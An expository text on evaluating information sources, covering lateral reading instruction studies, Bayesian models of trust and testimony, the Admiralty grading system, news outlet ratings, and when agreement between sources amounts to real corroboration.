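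Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, tested students with a photograph of flowers supposedly deformed by radiation near the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. One student used a reverse image search to find a site explaining that radiation was not the cause. Another test picture, of beetles covering the roof of a dog's mouth, looked just as unlikely but deserved at least moderate trust. So a strange picture is worth checking even for someone who is sure it is fake.

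To check where and when a picture was taken, a reader can compare its buildings, street signs and landscape with maps and other photographs of the place, and its weather and season with the claimed date. A match shows that the caption could be right. If a search finds no earlier copy, the picture could be either a new photograph or a new AI-made image. When an anonymous account posts a picture with no further details, there may not be enough information to judge it.

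To find the source of a video, one can search with a still image from it or a description of it. *Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) mentions a survey of 3,446 American high school students who saw a Facebook video that claimed to show ballot stuffing in the 2016 Democratic primaries. The video came from Russia, which a search for "2016 voter fraud video" would have revealed, but 52% of the students called it strong evidence of fraud in the United States. Even a video from the right place can mislead if someone has cut it. Caulfield gives the example of a clip that makes one person in a fight seem to be the aggressor because it leaves out how the fight began.

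### Can people learn to do this?

Brodsky and colleagues taught these moves to 136 first-year students at a public university and compared them with 94 others who took the usual civics course. The same four instructors taught both groups, so differences between teachers are less likely to explain the results. The lessons took six class sessions and three homework assignments. Afterwards, each student judged four items and got full marks on an item for checking other sources and reaching the right conclusion.

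The taught students got full marks on an average of 1.07 of the four items, compared with 0.03 for the others, but 39% of the taught students didn't get full marks on any item. When partial efforts also earned credit, the taught students' average score was about 1.5 standard deviations higher. After adjustment for other differences, their odds of getting full marks on an item were 36 times as high, though the data were compatible with anything from 7 to 185 times. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone in the other group got full marks.

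Breakstone and colleagues added four one-hour lessons to an online nutrition course. Average scores rose from 3.95 to 7.08 out of 13. When students had to judge a website that disputes mainstream climate science, the number who looked elsewhere rose from 3 to 67 out of 87. But only 36 of those 67 questioned the site for good reasons. The rest decided it was credible or rejected it for irrelevant reasons. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have come from taking a similar test twice.

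*Measuring what matters* describes a similar gap between finding information and understanding it. After five lessons, the share of a biology class's answers that showed lateral reading rose from 7% to 61%. Yet some students found the most important fact about a climate website, its funding from Exxon Mobil, and took it as a sign that the site was credible. Lessons therefore need to cover why a source's interests matter and how to discover them.

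In the best-known school trial, published in 2022 by Wineburg and colleagues, teachers gave 271 high school students six lessons on online reasoning, while 228 others took ordinary government classes. The researchers assigned whole classes to each group at random. Scores rose by 71% among the students who took the lessons and by 25% among the others, according to Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy—and Students Should, Too* (2022). Andrews reports that the students who took the lessons still earned only half of the possible points.

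Across 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to judge sources, the average gain was 0.42 standard deviations, and lessons in lateral reading had the largest effects. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small loss to a gain of more than one standard deviation. Brodsky and Wineburg each compared students who learned lateral reading with classmates who had no lessons in judging websites, so their results do not show how much better lateral reading is than a well-taught checklist.

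### Whether the gains last

In Canada, 2,278 pupils took CTRL-F, a course that teaches them to investigate sources, check claims and trace information. *Instruction Increases Canadian Students' Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2023) found that those who took a later test had kept their gains. CIVIX, which runs the course, reports in *The Evidence* that pupils' use of lateral reading rose from 11% to 59% of the time and had not declined six weeks after the course ended. CIVIX has an interest in that result, but outside psychologists planned the study and analysed the data.

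A larger test with adults was less encouraging. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,666 adults in Germany. Training in lateral reading and training in online search each slightly improved discernment, the ability to believe true claims more than false ones, but some of the effects were small enough to be due to chance. Two weeks later, all the groups had improved, including the untrained one, and the differences between them were no longer clear. Lateral reading seemed to help mostly by lowering trust in bad sources, and online search mostly by raising trust in good ones.

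Longer courses may have more lasting effects. *Informed Health Choices*, a ten-lesson school course tested in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, teaches the related skill of judging health claims. *What is the effect of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention* reports that in Rwanda, 58.2% of the pupils who took the course passed a test at the end of the term and 50.5% passed a year later, compared with about 19% in other schools both times. However, *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* found no lasting effect from lessons built into subjects such as history and psychology. Pupils rated both true and false news as more reliable at the later test, whether or not they had taken the lessons.

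It is harder to know whether people use these skills when nobody is testing them. Their own reports are not a reliable guide. Before their course, Brodsky's American students said they sometimes or often checked information in these ways for schoolwork, but only 7% did so successfully on even one of the four test items. People taking a test also know there is something to judge, whereas a post in a news feed comes with no such prompt. In the German trial, both kinds of training seemed to make people search for more information, and one Canadian teacher told CIVIX that pupils had started checking claims their parents had seen on Facebook. Neither result shows how often people stop to check when browsing for themselves, and Brodsky and colleagues left that question to later research.

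## Judging how reliable a source is

Once Anna knows who runs the institute, she still has to decide how far to trust them about vaccines. Sources can give false information because they lack access to the facts, lack the competence to understand them, or lie. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) point out in *Argument Content and Argument Source* that honesty is not enough, because truthful people still differ in expertise and in how they interpret evidence. Incentives can affect a source's access, competence and honesty. A company that profits from a drug may hide bad results, or it may honestly fail to look for them.

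| Part of reliability | Question to ask | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Could the source have seen or measured this? | Where they were, what documents they had, whether the account is first-hand |
| Competence | Would they have understood it correctly? | Training, tests of skill, past accuracy on similar questions |
| Honesty | Do they say what they believe? | Past lies, and whether their private and public statements match |
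| Incentive | What do they gain if people believe them, and lose if they are caught out? | Funding, employment, rivalries, penalties for error |

A source may be honest and knowledgeable but have had no access to the facts. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes while a man nearby names the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has no reason to doubt him until looking up and seeing that he is blindfolded. Access is often easier to check than honesty or knowledge, since other people may know where a witness was.

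When a source's reliability depends on several conditions, it makes sense to check the least certain one first. Suppose a colleague reports that the company will close an office. There is a 0.5 chance that she attended the meeting where managers decided this, a 0.9 chance that she would have understood the decision, and a 0.9 chance that she is being honest. If these are unrelated, the chance that all three hold is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.41. Proof of her honesty would raise that only to 0.45, but proof that she was at the meeting would raise it to 0.81.

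A speaker's manner is a poor guide to their honesty, though people often rely on it. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies in 2006 and found that people could tell lies from truths only 54% of the time. The speaker's past conduct and current incentives are usually better evidence.

If the source is passing on someone else's findings, the hearer has to assess both the source and whoever produced the findings. Merdes and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells a patient the result of a blood test. The doctor may be honest and highly competent, but the result could still be wrong if the laboratory tested the wrong sample.

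### Choosing between two experts

When experts disagree, a layperson usually knows too little to settle the question directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still favour one expert over another: their arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople have trouble judging experts by their arguments because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that they belong to the field and a layperson can't check them. Laypeople also can't tell how well the premises support the conclusion. They can still watch whether one expert in a debate answers every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never manages to answer back. Goldman takes this as some sign that the first expert knows more. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth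 replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more. The legal scholar Scott Brewer warned that a confident manner is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as in court.

The number of people who support a claim is also weak evidence by itself. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that relying on numbers is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's argument relies on a principle that isn't true in general. How much evidence each extra expert adds depends on how that expert came to agree.

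Credentials are also a form of agreement, since established experts award them to people who have mastered the methods and facts those experts consider fundamental. A credential is therefore only as good as its field. A school of astrologers could award diplomas to people who passed difficult exams, but the diplomas would be no evidence that their holders could predict anything. Checking experts' interests and biases helps most when only one of the experts has a stake in the answer.

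Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence available to a layperson. Someone who cannot follow an astronomer's calculations can still check whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, it is reasonable to trust the astronomer about things the layperson will never be able to see.

*Knowledge about skepticism* (2026) accepts that people can gain knowledge from experts, but denies that criteria like Goldman's can justify that knowledge in the way he wanted. It describes the criteria as ways to extend existing trust, not to avoid the need for it. Anna's situation makes this plausible. She can use an immunologist's degree as evidence only if she trusts the university, and a report about the immunologist's funding only if she trusts the journalist. The criteria can still help her choose between two immunologists if she already rightly trusts some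 institutions, but they would be of little use to someone who trusted none.

### Scoring past reports

The most direct way to learn how reliable a source is is to compare its past reports with what turned out to be true, an approach researchers call outcome-based. *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) illustrates this with a new pregnancy test. The makers try the test on many women and wait to see which of them are pregnant. If the test was positive for 95% of the pregnant women and 5% of the others, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19.

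Judging a source's reliability requires knowing how often it makes a claim when the claim is true and how often it does so when the claim is false, not just the share of its reports that are correct. If 5% of rumours about redundancies are true, a colleague who dismisses every rumour will be right 95% of the time. But she dismisses true rumours as readily as false ones, so her dismissals have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence about whether a rumour is true.

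A short record also needs some caution. One simple method starts from a modest assumption, that an unknown source is right about two times in three, and treats this as if it were a little evidence already collected:

estimated reliability = (correct reports + 2) / (all reports + 3)

A source who was right 8 times out of 10 gets an estimate of 10 / 13, or 0.77, and one who was right 80 times out of 100 gets 82 / 103, or 0.80. The estimates are similar, but the first is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.11 compared with 0.04 for the second. Both estimates depend on the scored reports being a fair sample, which they won't be if, for example, an investment adviser chose them for a brochure.

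Small errors in estimating a source's reliability often do little harm. Hahn and colleagues note that someone who misjudges the quality of their evidence will still reach the truth eventually if they have many independent pieces of evidence and are right about which side each one supports.

Communities can also learn from outcomes. In *The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust*, Douven and Kriegeskorte used real people's probability judgments to simulate people who gradually gave more weight to peers who outperformed them. The simulated people learned to defer to the better judges, and learned faster when they shared information about reputations.

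But people often can't check a source's claims against outcomes. A witness who has seen only one murder has no earlier murder testimony to check, and a jury may never find out whether the testimony it heard was true. Most people have no record of how often a particular climate scientist has been right. Without a record, people can simply assume the source is moderately reliable, or they can judge it by what it says.

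### Trusting a source less when it contradicts you

Anna trusted her acquaintance less because the vaccine claim seemed improbable, even though she did not know it was false. Researchers call this expectation-based updating.

Olsson's model, in which the hearer averages over every degree of reliability, also gives a rule for revising trust. Let *x* be a degree of reliability from 0 to 1, *M* the weighted average and *h* the credence in the claim. When the source affirms the claim, the weight that the hearer gives to each *x* changes as follows:

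new weight of x = old weight of x × [xh + (1 − x)(1 − h)] / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)]

The top bracket is the chance that a source with reliability *x* would make this report, and the bottom bracket is the average of that chance over all possible values of *x*. If the listener thinks the claim is improbable, the report shifts probability from high values of *x* to low ones.

Suppose Anna's initial weights rise in a straight line from 0 at *x* = 0 and have an average of 0.67. When she reads a claim by the acquaintance to which she had given a credence of 0.02, her credence rises to 0.04 and her trust falls to 0.51. If the acquaintance then makes a second, unrelated claim that she finds just as improbable, her credence in it rises only from 0.020 to 0.021, and her trust falls to 0.41. Because her trust is now below 0.5, a third such claim would lower her credence in that claim to 0.014. Anna now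 treats the acquaintance's word as evidence for the opposite, although she never found out whether any of the claims was false.

The order of reports also matters. If someone with the same starting trust and a credence of 0.5 hears a source affirm a claim three times and then deny it three times, their credence ends at 0.56, or at 0.44 if the denials come first. A person who kept their trust fixed would return to 0.5 either way. As Merdes and colleagues argue, this dependence on order is hard to see as rational. A hearer could avoid it by remembering every report and reassessing them all together, but they would then rely on their initial trust throughout, so they would not really learn whom to trust as they went along.

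### What the method costs in accuracy

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* to test whether expectation-based updating makes beliefs more accurate. A simulated person received ten reports on one claim from a single source. After each report, they revised how strongly they believed the claim and how much they trusted the source. The researchers varied the source's true reliability from 0 to 1 and ran every combination of settings 1,000 times. They compared the results with those of a simulated person who always assumed the source was right about two-thirds of the time.

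In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) report that the person who kept revising their trust did hardly any better than the one who never did, and slightly worse when the sources were good. Merdes and colleagues repeated the test with a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model, in which unreliable sources answer at random, and got almost the same results as with Olsson's model.

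Neither method could detect a consistent liar. In Olsson's model, hearing the same answer three times raises a person's credence in it from 0.5 to 0.90 and their trust in the source from 0.67 to 0.75. The reports would agree with one another whether the source was always right or always wrong, and the hearer has nothing else to compare them with. Starting with a trust of 0.5 would not help, because the hearer would learn nothing from the source.

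Simulated people who used Olsson's model estimated reliability better, and coped better with sources who were usually wrong, when they knew how often claims of that kind were true. But they still made large errors about many of these sources. When claims of that kind were nearly always true or nearly always false, they also relied so heavily on their expectations that they almost ignored good sources. This is a serious drawback for evaluating surprising information, because a good source's surprising reports are the ones most worth hearing.

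Expectation-based updating can also divide a group. In 2024 simulations, Hahn and colleagues called a group polarised if at least one member was more than 99.9% sure that a claim was true and another was more than 99.9% sure that it was false. When members did not communicate, groups with fixed trust never polarised, but some groups that revised their trust did. Communication made polarisation more common, and the combination of communication and revised trust was worse in larger groups. The simulated people placed more trust in those who agreed with them, and so gave less weight to the evidence that could have corrected them, even though they had no motive to favour either side.

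### Do people judge sources this way?

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave people claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium." Participants rated how convincing each claim was, from 0 to 10, before and after learning who had made it, for example a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Other participants rated the source before and after learning what they had claimed. The researchers then repeated both experiments with new participants.

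| Average change on a scale from 0 to 10 | First experiments | Repeat experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim, reliable source | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in the claim, unreliable source | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in the source, expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in the source, unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

In both versions of the experiment, people trusted a source more after it made an expected claim. Trust clearly fell after an unexpected claim only in the first version, and the result in the repeat was small enough to be chance. In a final experiment, 416 people rated a neutral claim, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem prevents heart attacks. People who had first seen the source say something expected rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher than those who had seen it say something unexpected, even though nobody had asked them about reliability.

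Collins and colleagues interpret the fall in belief after hearing from an unreliable source as a sign that people sometimes treat a claim from such a source as evidence against the claim, as Olsson's model allows. The fall may instead have come from how participants first rated the claim. They didn't yet know who had made it, and may have imagined someone fairly sensible. Learning that it came from a drug addict would then remove support they had assumed. A drug addict may also have a special reason to recommend Valium.

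People do not seem good at using sources that are usually wrong. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, participants picked the correct colour 64.4% of the time when their sources were reliably correct, but only 58.2% of the time when the sources were reliably wrong or unreliable. In practice, it is safer to ignore a bad source than to believe the opposite of what it says.

Before Anna judges a source less reliable because it contradicts her, she could ask what her own belief is based on, as she would with a persuasive argument. She could also ask whether the source might know something she doesn't.

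### When the evidence leaves trust open

Even a good track record can be hard to apply. Suppose a homeowner is 80% confident that her builder laid the new roof properly, but her neighbour, also a builder, says it will leak. The neighbour has given her good advice for years, but he bid for the job and lost.

If she judges the neighbour by his past advice, she might think he is right 90% of the time. Her credence that the roof is sound should then fall to 0.31 by Olsson's formula. If she judges him as a losing bidder criticising the winner, she might expect him to be right only 40% of the time, and her credence should rise to 0.86. Earman raised this difficulty about witnesses to miracles, whose reliability depends on which group one assigns them to.

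Some philosophers now argue that the evidence in such cases may favour neither group, and that either level of trust is then rationally permissible. They reject the objection that the homeowner should suspend judgment, arguing that scientists often have two respectable statistical models that give different answers, and that it is not irrational to keep using one of them provisionally. If she averaged the two figures, she would still have to decide how much weight to give each. On this view, practical considerations may guide the choice, such as the value of a relationship or the harm that misplaced trust could do.

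The argument is convincing about how hard it is to find a single correct figure, but less convincing about the role of practical considerations. The homeowner's friendship with either man has no bearing on whether the roof leaks. She also doesn't need to choose a figure to act sensibly. If her credence could reasonably be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.86, she has a good reason to pay for an inspection by someone who did not bid for the job.

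### The Admiralty grades

Intelligence services constantly have to judge sources, often without knowing for years whether a report was true. British naval intelligence developed a grading system around the time of the Second World War, and NATO forces and many police services have since used versions of it. An officer grades the source with a letter and the information with a number, so a report might be rated B2 or D4.

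| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgment, not that the report is bad. A stranger's first report would normally get an F.

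The two scales are separate because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. If an agent with an excellent record contradicts everything else on file, the report could be an A5. If aerial photographs confirm a story from a known fabricator, it could be an E1. A single grade would make both reports look mediocre and hide the conflict that most needs investigating. Separate grades also let the officer record that a report is surprising without immediately marking down its source, which guards against the main fault of expectation-based updating.

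In practice, people tend to blend the letter grade for the source with the number grade for the information. Baker, McKendry and Mace, who studied reports from US Army exercises in 1968, found that most grades fell into matching pairs such as B2 and C3. Officers may have had good reasons for some of these pairs, since reliable sources tend to provide better information. But if the letter nearly always predicts the number, the number adds very little.

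Readers also disagree about what the grades mean. In 1975, Michael Samet asked American army officers to turn the grades into probabilities. Their answers varied widely and depended more on the information grade than on the source grade. In 2023, David Mandel and colleagues reported two experiments with 52 professional intelligence analysts. The more the two grades conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with one another, and the less consistent they were when they judged the same combination again. The system therefore works worst for reports like A5 and E1, which were the reason for having two scales.

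Phrases such as "usually reliable" have no fixed value, and the grades come with no rule for combining them. Bayes' rule could serve as one. If a source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, its report has a likelihood ratio of 4. If an officer's credence in the claim is 0.1 based on everything else on file, the report should raise it to 0.31. But if the officer had already counted the report when grading the information, applying the rule would count it twice.

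### Ratings of news outlets

Several organisations grade news outlets for the public. NewsGuard, an American company, has scored websites out of 100 on nine criteria. The criterion worth the most, at 22 points, is whether a site repeatedly publishes false information. Others include whether it corrects errors, avoids deceptive headlines and discloses who owns it.

Raters mostly agree about which news outlets are better. Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in 2023 and found that they generally correlated highly. In a 2019 study by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, ordinary Americans rated how much they trusted 60 news sites. When the researchers gave Democrats and Republicans equal weight, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. But many of the 60 sites published fabricated or extremely partisan stories, and it is easier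 to agree that these are worse than a national newspaper than to rank two national newspapers. Raters could also agree because they share standards or blind spots, so their agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate.

An outlet's grade is an average, and its reliability can vary a great deal between subjects. Suppose an outlet publishes 1,000 stories a year and 20 are false. It is right 98% of the time and deserves a high grade. But if 40 of the stories are about health and 16 of those are false, only 60% of its health stories are right. Someone judging one of its health stories would want the second figure, which ratings of whole outlets don't provide.

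Readers also learn little from the grade about who supplied a particular story. If Anna finds a surprising story on a low-rated site, she can look for the original instead of rejecting the story, because the site may have copied a correct report from a news agency. Even in a high-rated newspaper, she should check whether the reporters confirmed the claim or only reported that somebody had made it, since the newspaper may be accurately quoting a politician's false statement.

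## When agreement between sources counts as corroboration

If Anna looks for better coverage of vaccines and autism, she may find four more websites that agree with the institute. If they rest on four separate studies, that would be corroboration, meaning support from further reports that did not derive from the first. But all four could repeat a 1998 paper by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield, which described twelve children and which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. That would be a false consensus, in which many outlets agree but all rest on one original source.

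Corroboration is strongest when sources are independent, meaning that, given whether the claim is true, one source's report does not change the probability of another's. Independent reports can still match. Two good thermometers in the same room usually show the same temperature because the room affects both, though neither affects the other. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) explains independence as the condition that only the fact a report describes may directly influence it.

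### A second and a third report

Take the earlier claim with a prior of 0.01. Its source had a 0.9 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source would affirm the claim half the time. One report had a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and raised the credence to 0.16. Now suppose that other sources, equally good and independent of the first, say the same thing. The hearer can multiply the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 19 for each report:

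two reports: 19 × 19 / 99 = 361 / 99, a credence of 0.78

three reports: 19 × 19 × 19 / 99 = 6,859 / 99, a credence of 0.99

In the 2,000 occasions imagined earlier, the claim was true on 20 and false on 1,980. Two sources would both affirm it on about 18 of the 20 and about 5 of the 1,980, so they would be right on about 18 of the 23 occasions when both affirmed it.

The first source also regains trust, which its own report had lowered from 0.9 to 0.15. With a second report, the trust becomes

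0.01 × 0.9 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95² + 0.99 × 0.05²) = 0.00855 / 0.0115 ≈ 0.74

A third report raises it to 0.93, slightly above where it began, which bears out McGrew's point that agreement can restore a witness's credibility.

Mediocre sources can also provide strong evidence if they are independent. If each has only a 0.5 chance of being reliable, its report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Five independent reports have a combined ratio of 243 and raise a credence of 0.01 to 0.71. If four of the five copied the fifth, the credence rises only to 0.03.

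Agreement between independent reports doesn't support a claim if none of the reports supports it alone. If every report has a likelihood ratio of 1, the combined ratio is still 1, however many reports there are. The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued instead that if witnesses are independent, enough agreement eventually leaves truth-telling as the only explanation, even if no witness had any credibility alone. C. I. Lewis, whose work BonJour was discussing, held that each report must give at least a little support by itself. Olsson sides with Lewis.

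### When the second source may have copied

A source that simply repeats another would agree whether the claim was true or false, so its report has a ratio of 1 and leaves the credence at 0.16. Usually the hearer doesn't know whether there was any copying. Let *c* be the chance that the second source copied the first. Once the first has affirmed the claim, the chance that the second does too is

c + (1 − c) × 0.95 if the claim is true, and c + (1 − c) × 0.05 if it is false.

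If *c* is 0.5, these are 0.975 and 0.525. The second report then has a ratio of 0.975 / 0.525, or 1.86, and the credence rises only to 0.26.

| Chance that the second source copied | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Credence after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 |

Even a one in ten chance of copying makes the second report much less informative. The credence falls more than proportionally because agreement is evidence of copying. After the first report, the claim is still probably false, so an independent source would have only a 0.19 chance of affirming it, while a copying source would be certain to. If the chance of copying was 0.5 before the second report, it should be 0.84 afterwards. So when two outlets publish the same unlikely story on the same day, it is sensible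 to suspect that one copied the other.

A source that hears a story from someone else and decides whether to repeat it falls between copying and full independence. Suppose a newspaper repeats 90% of the true stories it gets from an agency and 45% of the false ones, because its editors catch some mistakes. It is twice as likely to publish a true story as a false one, so its decision to publish would raise a credence from 0.16 to 0.28. It therefore helps to ask whether a second source would have found out if the first had been wrong.

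### Too odd not to be true

Independent witnesses can be especially convincing when they agree on something strange. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen is usually taken to have claimed that the less probable two witnesses' matching information was beforehand, the more confident a hearer may be that it is true. Bovens and Hartmann call this "too odd not to be true" reasoning. Olsson objected in 2002 that in the most straightforward case, a lower prior probability leaves the hearer less confident, even after both witnesses have spoken.

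The answer depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. Suppose that each of two independent witnesses has a 0.5 chance of being reliable. On a yes-or-no question, a randomising witness says yes half the time, so each report has a ratio of 3 and the two together have a ratio of 9. Now suppose instead that the witnesses have to say which of *n* equally likely suspects committed a robbery. A randomising witness names any particular suspect with a chance of only 1/n. One report then has a ratio of

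(0.5 + 0.5/n) / (0.5/n) = n + 1

and two matching reports multiply the prior odds, which are 1 to n − 1, by (n + 1)².

| Prior | Two witnesses say yes | One witness names a suspect | Two witnesses name the same suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.505 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.5005 | 0.999 |

Olsson's objection holds in the yes-or-no column. In the last column, Cohen's claim is nearly right, although the credence dips to 0.89 with three suspects before rising. If two people knew nothing and guessed at random among a thousand suspects, they would pick the same one only once in a thousand times, so their agreement would be very surprising. Olsson accepted that something like Cohen's claim is true when agreement would be surprising in this way.

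Bovens and Hartmann, writing with Branden Fitelson and Josh Snyder, replied in 2002 that there was much more truth in the claim than Olsson allowed. They pointed out that the witnesses in Olsson's model were not independent in the usual sense, and they doubted that Cohen had meant exactly the claim Olsson attacked. Olsson answered that they had improved the model but had failed to defend Cohen.

Part of the dispute was over how strongly agreement supports a claim, as opposed to how probable the claim ends up. The answer depends on how one measures support. For example, the same report might raise credence in one claim from 0.01 to 0.16 and in another from 0.5 to 0.95. Measured by the difference, the second claim gains more support, since its credence rises by 0.45 rather than 0.15. Measured by the ratio, the first gains more, since it becomes 16 times as probable while the second becomes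 less than twice as probable.

As with the lottery, it helps to ask how likely a mistaken or dishonest source would be to say this particular thing. If two strangers separately say that a café had a llama behind the counter, they are probably telling the truth, because two people making something up would be unlikely to both choose a llama. Two people who separately report a flying saucer also agree on something improbable, but both have seen flying saucers in films, so their agreement is much less surprising and much weaker evidence. Toby Pilditch, David Lagnado and their colleague Lagator found that people generally miss the extra value of agreement on an unlikely claim. The researchers linked this to a tendency to neglect how common things are.

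### Asking the same source again

Most people would rather hear from two sources than hear from one source twice. Philosophers of science hold a general version of this view, the variety-of-evidence thesis, which says that more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly if everything else is equal. It works in the running example. Suppose the hearer asks the first source twice, and an unreliable source answers afresh at random each time. Then

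P(both reports | true) = r + (1 − r)a² = 0.925

P(both reports | false) = (1 − r)a² = 0.025

The ratio is 37, and the credence rises to 0.27, compared with 0.78 for two independent sources.

The thesis is not always true, however, as Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed. In Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, two instruments turn out to be better than one used twice only if

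(1 − r)(1 − a) < 1/2

Two positive results from one instrument can raise credence in a hypothesis more than one positive result from each of two such instruments. This can happen only if each instrument is more likely to be unreliable than reliable and *a*, the probability that an unreliable instrument gives a positive result, is below 0.5. For example, if an instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, *a* is 0.1, and the prior is 0.1, two positive results from that instrument raise the credence to 0.74, while one each from two such instruments raises it only to 0.58. An instrument producing random results would give two positives in a row only once in a hundred tries, so the repetition is good evidence that the instrument works.

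The exception rarely applies to people, because a person who has lied once tends to repeat the same lie. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, found that varied evidence is better after all if unreliable sources are consistently biased rather than random. The question is still open. A later paper, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, finds further exceptions, which can arise however likely the sources are to be unreliable. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) objects that in both earlier models an unreliable instrument supplies no relevant information, and proposes a different account of reliability.

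The same arithmetic applies to sources that share a method. If two laboratories use the same test, which has a 0.9 chance of being sound, and a faulty test would give each of them a random answer, their agreement is no stronger evidence than one source giving the same answer twice. If the fault would give both laboratories the same wrong answer, the second result adds no evidence.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that further statements from one source can weaken a case. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a man committed a burglary. If he did, there is a 0.4 chance that he owns a crowbar and, independently, a 0.4 chance that he has just paid off his debts. If he did not, each chance is 0.05. An informant has a 0.3 chance of being reliable, and if unreliable, says yes to 70% of questions regardless of the truth. When the informant confirms the crowbar, the detective's credence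 that the man is guilty rises to 0.55. When the same informant also confirms the debts, it falls to 0.53, because the informant now seems less likely to be reliable. It would have risen to 0.59 if a separate informant of the same quality had confirmed the debts.

### How well people notice shared sources

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) gives a real example of false consensus. More than 80% of the blogs in a study of climate change denial relied for their claims about polar bears on one person, who had done no relevant research. Yousif and colleagues ran five experiments, with 240 participants each, to test whether readers take into account that several sources may rely on the same one.

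In the first, people read invented articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read one pessimistic article and four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert. Another group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, their confidence that the economy would improve.

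| Experiment | Extra confidence with four separate sources | Extra confidence with one source repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| Japan again, after naming the sources | 14 points | 11 points |
| Japan again, among people who had said separate sources were more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
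| Articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

The extra confidence is relative to the comparison group. In the first four experiments, the difference between separate and repeated sources was small enough to be due to chance. Participants in every group recognised the sources they had seen much better than they would have by guessing, so inattention does not explain this. Half of the people in the fourth experiment said beforehand that articles citing separate sources were more believable, but they still gave the repeated source nearly as much weight.

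Some of this trust in a repeated source may be reasonable. Readers could have thought that journalists check an expert before citing them, like the newspaper that repeats more true stories than false ones. The student essays made that explanation less likely, and all the essays in favour contained the same six facts, so people who read more of them did not learn more. But students might still have chosen the source they found most persuasive. People may also trust a repeated source slightly less than separate ones. Yousif and colleagues found this difference in the third experiment when they removed the most extreme fifth of the ratings at each end, and found it again when they repeated the experiment.

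The bear was different because seeing a bear takes no expertise, and a second newspaper quoting the same pupil obviously hasn't seen the bear. Four experts on economics are less clearly independent, because they may all have used the same figures. Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues tested this explanation in four experiments in 2022. When it was unclear whether the original sources were independent, people again gave similar weight to agreement between several sources and repetition of a single source. When the materials stressed that the sources had separate data, people gave more weight to agreement between sources.

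The number of reports may matter too. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes two experiments in which people saw more and more posts supporting a claim on an imitation social media site. Repeated and independent sources had similar effects after a few posts, but independent sources became more persuasive than repeated ones as the posts accumulated.

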